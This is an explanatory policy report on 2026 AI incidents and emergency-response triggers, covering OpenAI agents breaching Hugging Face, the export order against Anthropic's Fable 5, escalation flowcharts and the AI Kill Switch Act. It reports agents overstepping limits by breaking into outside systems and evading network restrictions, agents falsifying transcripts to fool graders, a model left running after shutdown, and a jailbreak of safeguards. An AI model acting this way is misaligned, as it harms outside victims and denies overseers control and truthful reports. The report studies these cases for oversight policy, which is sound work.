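| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Exact dates unknown; the earliest event was in April | Unknown | About three months or more for the earliest, to July 30 |
| Three companies (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | At least three months, May to September |
| July test runs (UK institute) | Unknown | Unknown | Days; exact dates unknown |

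Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected a breach before the developer did. It is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, and the attack on it involved thousands of actions a day. A quieter intrusion into an old government portal at Services Australia went unnoticed until the developer looked for it. Most victims will probably resemble Services Australia more than Hugging Face, so they will depend on the developer's records.

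The table also covers only a small part of what happened. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50,000 terabytes of data for more. The known intervals come from published cases, and the slowest cases may still be undiscovered.

### Did any law require a report?

The Hugging Face breach came closest to meeting a legal threshold. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement from Hugging Face that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets linked to hacking exercises. That leaves the one trigger in California's SB 53 that doesn't require harm, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

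METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that they appeared to have run different commands. OpenAI says the models were trying to fool automatic graders, and that it saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. A regulator could reply that a developer's automatic graders are part of its monitoring. To meet California's definition, the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the falsifications METR saw were small experiments. The breach as a whole was much more alarming, but the definition doesn't count a break-in as such.

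The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might also have applied to OpenAI. It is unclear whether the code covers an unreleased model that attacks another company, but the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

The Medicare breach met none of these thresholds because the agent took only aggregate statistics and file names. Companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. HeadTopics says the Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

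OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developer or user didn't intend (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). On September 16 it published its own framework, with six incident reports. The Medicare breach wasn't among them, although OpenAI had known about it for five weeks. Under the framework, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". Withholding details from the public makes sense while other attackers could still exploit a flaw, but it doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the victim.

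### When developers stopped their own work

Several times in 2026, developers suspended training or tests because of what their agents had done. Each pause worked much like an emergency declaration made by the developer.

OpenAI's first broad pause came after an outsider had been harmed. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym, and by July 23 it had shut down all known work with the family of research models involved, though it found another version still running on July 29. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. Work can restart only case by case, under new restrictions. OpenAI's report says that responders kept executives informed, but it doesn't say who ordered the shutdown. It lists clearer "decision rights" over pauses among its planned improvements, so staff may not have known in July who had the authority to stop which work.

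In August OpenAI again suspended the training that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A fixed-length pause gives engineers time to make repairs, but reaching the end date doesn't by itself show that the repairs worked.

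OpenAI needed much less evidence for its next pause. On September 20 an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and by September 25 had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). But the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If the first account is right, OpenAI acted on a near miss, since the contact with the chatbot caused no known harm. In June, by contrast, its staff had seen agents probing a network and let the test continue.

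OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It decides which models count as its most capable, what the safeguards must achieve and when it is confident enough. No regulator approved the start of any of these pauses, and none has to approve their end. A company under commercial pressure could therefore restart too early without breaking any rule, although it would have to defend the decision if another agent escaped.

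OpenAI's new alert procedure removes some of this discretion. The most severe alerts now reach staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued by default. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but no outsider has confirmed this. Faster alerts alone might not have helped, because staff had already received two by July 5. The 30-minute rule might have helped, since the staff on duty on June 27 had established that the activity was real.

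The procedure sets no comparable deadline for warning victims. OpenAI's plan calls for coordinating notice to affected parties "where appropriate", but doesn't specify how soon.

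## What happened when the US government restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Unlike the pauses described above, which the developers chose themselves, this one followed a government order. The department didn't call this an emergency, but its order worked much like an emergency declaration because one official's formal decision had immediate legal force.

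### From release to return

The two models are the same underlying system with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to find weaknesses in their own software. Fable 5, the public version, has additional safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests. A jailbreak is a way round such safeguards.

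| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have found a jailbreak for Fable 5 |
| June 12 | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reaches Anthropic at 5:21 p.m.; by about 10 p.m. both models are offline |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
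| June 26 | Lutnick allows more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, though both describe less than a day. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and didn't explain the threat. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with senior officials.

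### How an export rule shut off a model worldwide

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

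Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

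American export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company cut off everyone.

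The government may have intended that result. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising he would have to take the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, Lutnick used a restriction on foreigners to withdraw the models from Americans too. A commentary from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, suggests that the order targeted foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

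It's doubtful whether the law allowed even the restriction on foreigners. Someone using Fable 5 sends a request and receives an answer, but not the model's weights. As Mayer Brown points out, the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

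Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that foreign companies could copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, but finds this a strained reading of the rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority was at least plausible because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later.

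### What did the evidence show?

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy spoke to Bessent. Its sources said that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to Bessent. But a source told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon wouldn't discuss the details.

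By Anthropic's account, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the order, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. But it had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

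Anthropic ran those tests itself and stood to gain a great deal from the result, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Freifeld reported for Reuters that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

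The government has published much less. In his letter, Lutnick asserted an unacceptable risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence but gave no supporting facts. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The government hasn't released any such review, so that claim remains unconfirmed.

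The fullest on-the-record account came from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. At a House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026) in July, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, but didn't give its findings. About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, so any new tests before the order must have been quick.

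Officials were already worried before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The company named in press accounts denied this, and a source close to Anthropic said the lab had promptly cut off access when asked. If these worries contributed to the order, disproving Amazon's report wouldn't have been enough to end it.

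The two sides were also partly addressing different questions, since Anthropic focused on what Amazon had found and officials could worry about what someone might find next. Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, but they can't rule out that a better jailbreak would. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and an administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. Officials could therefore treat even a minor failure as a warning. Anthropic replied that it had expected minor failures and had several layers of defence, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon found, but outsiders can't tell how close anyone was to finding something worse.

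### Did Anthropic refuse to help?

According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A Politico excerpt headed *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Amodei asked for more time and information but wouldn't commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

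In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that there was no real issue and it would do nothing. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Both sources could be partly right, since Amodei could have declined to withdraw the model that afternoon but offered to investigate.

Officials had reason not to rely on Anthropic's judgement alone, because the company would bear the cost of a withdrawal and had just filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also had reason to be surprised. It says the government explicitly approved Fable 5 before its release, although a source close to the company said only that the government hadn't objected. If the government did approve the model, it could still have changed its mind when new evidence appeared, but it would have had more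 reason to explain that evidence.

### What ended the restriction

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the jailbreak. CAISI and the NSA decided the first changes weren't good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, and Anthropic made more.

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards, because Lutnick could limit it to a list of organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter of June 26, which exempted those organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

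Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that praise covers the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the shutdown, but it comes from Anthropic's summary, not a published CAISI report. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints about restricted coding tasks and basic biology questions.

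Lutnick's June 30 letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic publicly promised more, including early government access to test future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so.

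### The order as a declaration rule

| Part | The order of June 12 |
|---|---|
| Declarer | The Commerce Secretary, at the President's direction according to Axios |
| Evidence | No supporting facts in the letter |
| Threshold | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence; no published standard for jailbreaks |
| Notice | 90 minutes according to Anthropic; several hours according to officials |
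| Proportionality | Every foreign national, and in practice every user, of both models, though the reported jailbreak concerned only Fable 5 |
| Appeal | No hearing beforehand; Anthropic could apply for a licence or go to court |
| Expiry | None; the order applied "until further notice" |

It was at least clear who made the decision, but few people could check it. Kessler told Congress that this kind of letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Many agencies took part in the talks that followed, after the models had gone offline.

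The government had a good case for acting before the evidence was complete. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, in which the government stops the export first and judges the technical merits later. Anthropic could switch the models back on, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. The company that gave the warning also had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Waiting for certainty might have given attackers time to find the same jailbreak.

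That argument could justify a stop of a few days, but it is weaker for an 18-day stop. If other models could give attackers the same help and stayed online, removing Fable 5 prevented very little, unless officials had good reason to fear a more serious jailbreak. The organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair their own weaknesses lost it for two weeks. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders. A narrower first step, such as suspending only Fable 5 for 72 hours, would have given the government time to test the report and required it to decide again on Monday.

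The government's secrecy is harder to justify than its speed. Officials had good reason to keep the jailbreak confidential, but they could have published their standard and what Anthropic had to do to meet it. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for this information and the factual basis of the order in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Without an answer, another developer couldn't know whether a similar flaw would force its own model offline.

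Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If the government had good reasons for the order, publishing them would have helped both it and Anthropic.

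The order restricting the two models may also change how companies behave. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the government had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow that voluntary path. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, calls the result essentially a licensing regime whose rules officials invent as they go. Developers may therefore consult the government sooner, but they may also be slower to share a minor jailbreak with anyone if a partner could lose its main product as a result.

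Anthropic objected to the procedure but accepted that a government could block a model. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to stop the release of models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale could have shortened the argument in June, although the companies writing this one also make or sell the models it would be used to assess.

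## What evidence could trigger a response before harm is confirmed?

The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 because of what the model might help attackers do, but it published no standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify a restriction. Several researchers have tried to write such standards in advance. Their proposals use different triggers: an event, a failed safety claim, a test result or a rising rate of harm.

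### Eight questions

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal, a flowchart for deciding whether an incident needs several governments to act together. The user works through eight questions and reaches one of three results: escalate, which mobilises other governments; alert, which brings information or technical help; or discard. The team tried the flowchart on the ten incidents mentioned earlier.

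1. Was AI a cause? If so, the incident goes forward, however uncertain the link. Officials discard it only if they are fairly confident that AI played no part.
2. Is the AI system in scope? The flowchart excludes no field, not even the military.
3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? If so, escalate.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If it shares a root cause with other recent incidents, officials judge their combined harm.
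5. Is the harm severe? Officials place it in one of ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and rate it from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 means escalate.
6. Does the response need other countries? Escalate if two or more countries have confirmed harm. Also escalate if harm is spreading across borders and is either permanent or impossible to contain without action abroad. Other cross-border spread produces an alert.
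7. Has a contained incident done permanent damage that affects other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss? Send an alert if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could happen at another developer or in another country.

Any one of three events is an immediate trigger:

- a model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
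- someone has copied the weights of a model that would be significantly useful to wrongdoers without its safeguards, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained;
- the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents.

Gomez and colleagues chose these events because there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Like the WHO's four always-notifiable diseases, these events need no assessment of severity. In the theft imagined earlier, if the model was dangerous enough, the company would escalate on April 5, 2027, the day it discovered the loss and 43 days before California's deadline.

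The trigger for lost control requires the developer to prove that it has control. OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on July 20, 2026, but found another version of the research model still running on July 29, so it arguably lacked confirmed control between those dates. But people apply the flowchart only once they suspect a problem, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise the attack.

To judge whether damage is permanent, officials consider four kinds of recovery in order: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the model and its data, and restoring social conditions such as public trust. At first they use the worst estimate that fits the evidence, because if they wrongly downgrade an incident, they may permanently lose a chance to act. But almost any new kind of incident could look irreversible on its first day.

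Gomez and colleagues leave open which institution would apply the flowchart. They offer a threshold and a list of relevant evidence, but no declarer.

### Ten test cases

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | A "red line" under SB 53 |
| xAI's Grok makes sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Large numbers, spread across borders |
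| Chatbots cause or worsen psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border spread, with some deaths |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| The same campaign plants false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to reverse |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook | Alert | Near miss |
| An agent publishes an attack on a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Could become severe if many agents did it |
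| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No evidence that AI was involved |
| Israel's military uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
| A ChatGPT user carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not shown to be a cause |

One of the three discarded cases involved ricin. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used AI. AI may still have played a part, and under the first question officials should keep a doubtful case open while they investigate. Gomez and colleagues consider adding a "hold for investigation" result for suspected weapons cases. If investigators had confirmed that a model helped to produce the ricin, the flowchart would have escalated the case at once.

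The military case would probably have received the highest severity rating of the ten. Israeli forces reportedly used AI systems to identify 37,000 targets, with about 20 seconds of human review for each, though the military disputes this account. The team discarded the case because it was military, which contradicts its rule that no field is out of scope. The team suggests referring such cases to another body.

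Before the Canadian shooting in February 2026, OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity. It didn't alert the police because the conversations did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Gomez and colleagues treat ChatGPT as a possible way to detect the danger rather than a cause of it, so the flowchart excludes this case, the only one of the ten in which a developer allegedly had a warning of deaths and told nobody. They suggest that repeated failures of this kind might count as a hazard.

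The same team designed the flowchart, chose the incidents and judged the results, so the test is weak evidence that the flowchart works. Because the team picked difficult and unusual cases, the five escalations out of ten don't show how often real incidents would qualify. None of the ten involved confirmed weapons assistance, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control. The team therefore tested the immediate triggers, which matter most before harm occurs, only in imagined variations.

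The scoring also varies within the paper. The psychological harm never reaches level 4 in the discussion but is rated 4 in the appendix. The Grok images case escalates because of its severity in one passage and because the images crossed borders in another. The espionage case escalates on a "red line", although none of the three immediate triggers mentions cyberattacks. If one team can reach different answers with no emergency under way, officials in different countries would probably disagree more often during one.

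### Why existing rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues find three faults in how reporting rules are written. The rules require confirmed harm, apply to incidents one at a time, and use legal terms that nobody can test quickly. Even a well-written trigger fails if nobody has defined the harm or the responsible person can't see the data.

The statutes mostly support the first criticism, since SB 53 and the EU's AI Act generally require a response only after harm occurs. The main exceptions are California's deception trigger, Europe's qualified alerts and the Code of Practice's deadline for reporting stolen weights. The paper sometimes includes property damage in California's trigger for stolen weights, but SB 53's reporting duty does not cover it. The difference may arise because the paper cites section 1107 of California's Labor Code, which is part of SB 53's whistleblower rules.

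California's thresholds for catastrophic harm apply to a single incident. DORA requires banks to add related incidents together, but neither law has a similar requirement. The flowchart combines incidents within about 30 days if they share a technical component, 60 days if people were using different systems in similar ways, and 90 days if different models independently showed the same harmful behaviour. These limits can separate incidents that have the same cause. If a faulty update to one model caused dosing errors at clinics on March 1, March 20 and April 25, officials would judge the third error alone because it came 36 days after the second.

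Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's phrase "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as an example of untestable language. To apply it, an engineer on a night shift would have to know every such obligation and decide whether the company's model had caused a breach. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and trying them on real cases.

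Filling the gaps in the data would require competitors to cooperate. A developer can check whether its own incidents share a component, but only a central body with several companies' records could reliably notice that different models are failing in the same way. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest starting with combined totals from different developers, which would improve detection before a full data-sharing system exists.

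### When an event weakens a safety claim

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes a trigger based on the developer's own claims. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a national security case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" made in the national security case. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.

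Nuclear plants already report failed safeguards before harm is confirmed. In 2024 the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a secondary containment barrier hadn't worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't meaningfully help someone with technical skills but no cybersecurity expertise intercept the signals that control critical infrastructure. Its evidence is an experiment in which volunteers who used the model did no better than those who didn't. Staff then find logs in which the model guides a user through such an attack on an electricity substation. This contradicts the claim, so the company must notify the agency within 24 hours. It doesn't have to find out first whether the user carried out the attack or anyone lost power, and the agency can warn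 the grid operator. Under SB 53, the company would have to report this only if the attack caused catastrophic harm.

Suppose the case covered attacks on infrastructure but not malware, and the logs show that the model helped a novice write and spread a computer virus. The company could argue that there was no incident because no specific claim had failed. The proposal acknowledges that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible. It suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and that the list of dangers is complete. The virus would then weaken the claim that the list is complete.

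That remedy could catch a risk that nobody foresaw, but someone must again make the judgement that the written case was meant to settle in advance. A company might agree that its model had helped to spread a virus and still call the overall risk acceptable. The proposal also sets no standard for how much an event must weaken a claim. One successful jailbreak slightly weakens the claim that a model's safeguards are reliable, and users of a popular model may find many jailbreaks.

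The scheme would also have missed most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it covers only publicly released models and most of those agents ran on an unreleased one. Developers could in principle write national security cases before using a model internally.

### Warning signs of lost control

Somani and colleagues name three abilities that could help a model escape human oversight: deception, self-preservation and copying itself without human help. Researchers have already seen signs of all three in advanced models. Developers are best placed to see these signs, but if a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can change the model and run it where nobody is watching.

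The RAND team found no clear threshold for an emergency response, partly because nobody has settled what the early signs of an emergency are. Experts disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control, how far safeguards offset them, and which signs are most reliable. Companies also handle escalation differently. A good test result offers only limited reassurance, since a model may behave differently in a test.

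It is therefore hard to turn a warning sign into a probability. Suppose a model lies to its testers. One expert might put the chance that it will escape during the next month at 5%, and another at 0.05%. In the earlier example, a shutdown was worthwhile above 2% and a one-day pause above 0.2%, so the first estimate would justify both measures and the second would justify neither.

Waiting for agreement is also dangerous. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

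### What a model can do and what it has done

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as find and exploit a software flaw. Some companies already tie protections to such tests through if-then commitments, and a government could use the same results to trigger its own response. The main advantage is that testers can find a dangerous ability before the public has the model.

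A test result shows what a model can do, but a model that could help someone build a weapon may never have helped anyone. Amazon's finding about Fable 5, for example, concerned an ability rather than an attack. An ability also lasts as long as the model does, so an official who declared an emergency over it would have no obvious time to end the emergency.

Gomez and colleagues want continuous monitoring for patterns of incidents, partly because they consider test-based triggers unreliable. A model may perform worse in a test than in use, or its developer may not try hard enough to find its limits.

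Test results are more useful for interpreting later alarms. In the earlier example, making real events ten times as common raised the chance that an alarm was real from 8% to 48%. If tests show that a new model is much better at escaping than the last one, officials have reason to expect more real events and to act on weaker signs. The flowchart's trigger for stolen weights already combines an ability with an event, since it excludes the theft of a harmless model.

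### Slow, widespread harm

Single-event triggers work badly for harm that builds up across many people. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one fake image from Grok might rate 2 or 3 on their severity scale, while millions together would rate 4 or 5. The combined harm still fits the scale poorly, because level 4 describes tangible losses more clearly than distress or humiliation. The scale also never counts level 3 harm in several categories as level 4, and it rates harm to a child the same as harm to an adult.

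The flowchart has the opposite problem once officials recognise such harm, because it always leads them to escalate. People use the major chatbots all over the world, so the harm always crosses borders.

Gomez and colleagues borrow a remedy from banking, a trigger based on an abnormal change. It needs agreement on how much change to tolerate, as well as the shared categories and continuous data that are still missing. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users have risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude had distorted people's beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and a mild potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The companies measured different things, OpenAI by user and Anthropic by conversation, so nobody can combine the figures or use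 them to say which product does more harm.

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of a million users each week and normally finds 700 with these risk factors. It has agreed to tolerate a rise of up to 20%, to 840. Chance would typically move the count by about 26, so a count of 840 would almost certainly reflect a real change. With a sample of 10,000 users, the normal count would be only seven, and the developer couldn't distinguish a 20% rise from chance.

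The baseline matters as much as the sample. If the rate of harm rises by 2% a week and the developer compares each week only with the one before, the increase never exceeds the tolerance, although the rate nearly triples in a year. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline would catch the rise in the tenth week. The trigger should also cover the total number of people affected, because if the number of users doubles and the rate of harm stays the same, twice as many people are harmed.

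A higher count could mean that the model had become more dangerous, but it could also mean that more people in distress were turning to chatbots or that the developer had improved its detection. The increase would be a good reason to investigate and compare figures with other developers before declaring an emergency.

### Who could avoid each trigger?

| Trigger | What someone must observe | Who holds the data | How a developer could avoid it |
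|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons assistance, stolen weights or lost control | The event, or a lack of confirmed control | Mainly the developer | Keep poor logs, or describe the help as less than expert |
| Pattern of incidents | A shared cause | Several developers and deployers | Record related failures under different causes |
| Weakened safety claim | An event that undermines the written case | Mainly the developer | Make few claims, or word them narrowly |
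| Warning signs of lost control | Deception, self-preservation or self-copying | The developer; perhaps nobody, if the weights are public | Monitor less, or treat the behaviour as a software fault |
| Dangerous ability | A test result | The developer and any outside testers | Choose easy tests, or postpone them |
| Abnormal rate of harm | A rise above the baseline | Each developer, for its own users | Change the definition or the baseline |

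A developer can weaken every one of these triggers by looking less closely. Early triggers need rules on what companies must log and test, and someone outside the company who can check. The logging rules matter because outside testers can repeat a capability test but can't recreate missing logs. American health-privacy rules offer a partial model, since an organisation can't postpone its deadline for reporting a breach by failing to look for one.

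### Would authorities drown in reports?

Critics can argue that broad triggers would produce too many false alarms. In the earlier example, monitoring software raised 10,890 alarms, most of them false. If a developer forwarded them all, one official spending an hour on each would need about six years to review them. Gomez and colleagues accept that too broad a definition could overwhelm responders. If developers forward only the alarms they consider serious, the authority gets a manageable number, but each company chooses which ones to send using its own private threshold.

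An authority could make reports easy to file and reserve the larger response for a few of them. Nuclear plants treat Unusual Events this way, and the flowchart's alerts could serve a similar purpose. The authority could also let developers group repeated episodes with the same cause into one report, which would make patterns easier to see.

The objection that early triggers would produce too many reports applies more to vague triggers than to early ones. Thefts of a frontier model's weights should be rare, so a duty to report them immediately would add little to anyone's workload. But a duty to report every event that weakens a safety claim could produce hundreds of reports a week unless the agency first decides how much weakening must be reported.

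## Who should be able to order an AI system shut down?

A trigger is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. In 2026, a bill in the US Congress proposed giving that authority over AI to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and a report for California's governor proposed giving it to state officials. Neither proposal had become law by the start of December 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

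Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that a company would have to build a way to stop its model and use it if the Secretary ordered it to, but the government would not get a switch of its own.

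The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text Lieu's office published, covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers would therefore be exempt, unless the Secretary changed the definitions, which the bill requires the Secretary to update every year.

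The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither could veto an order. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means any of these events outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
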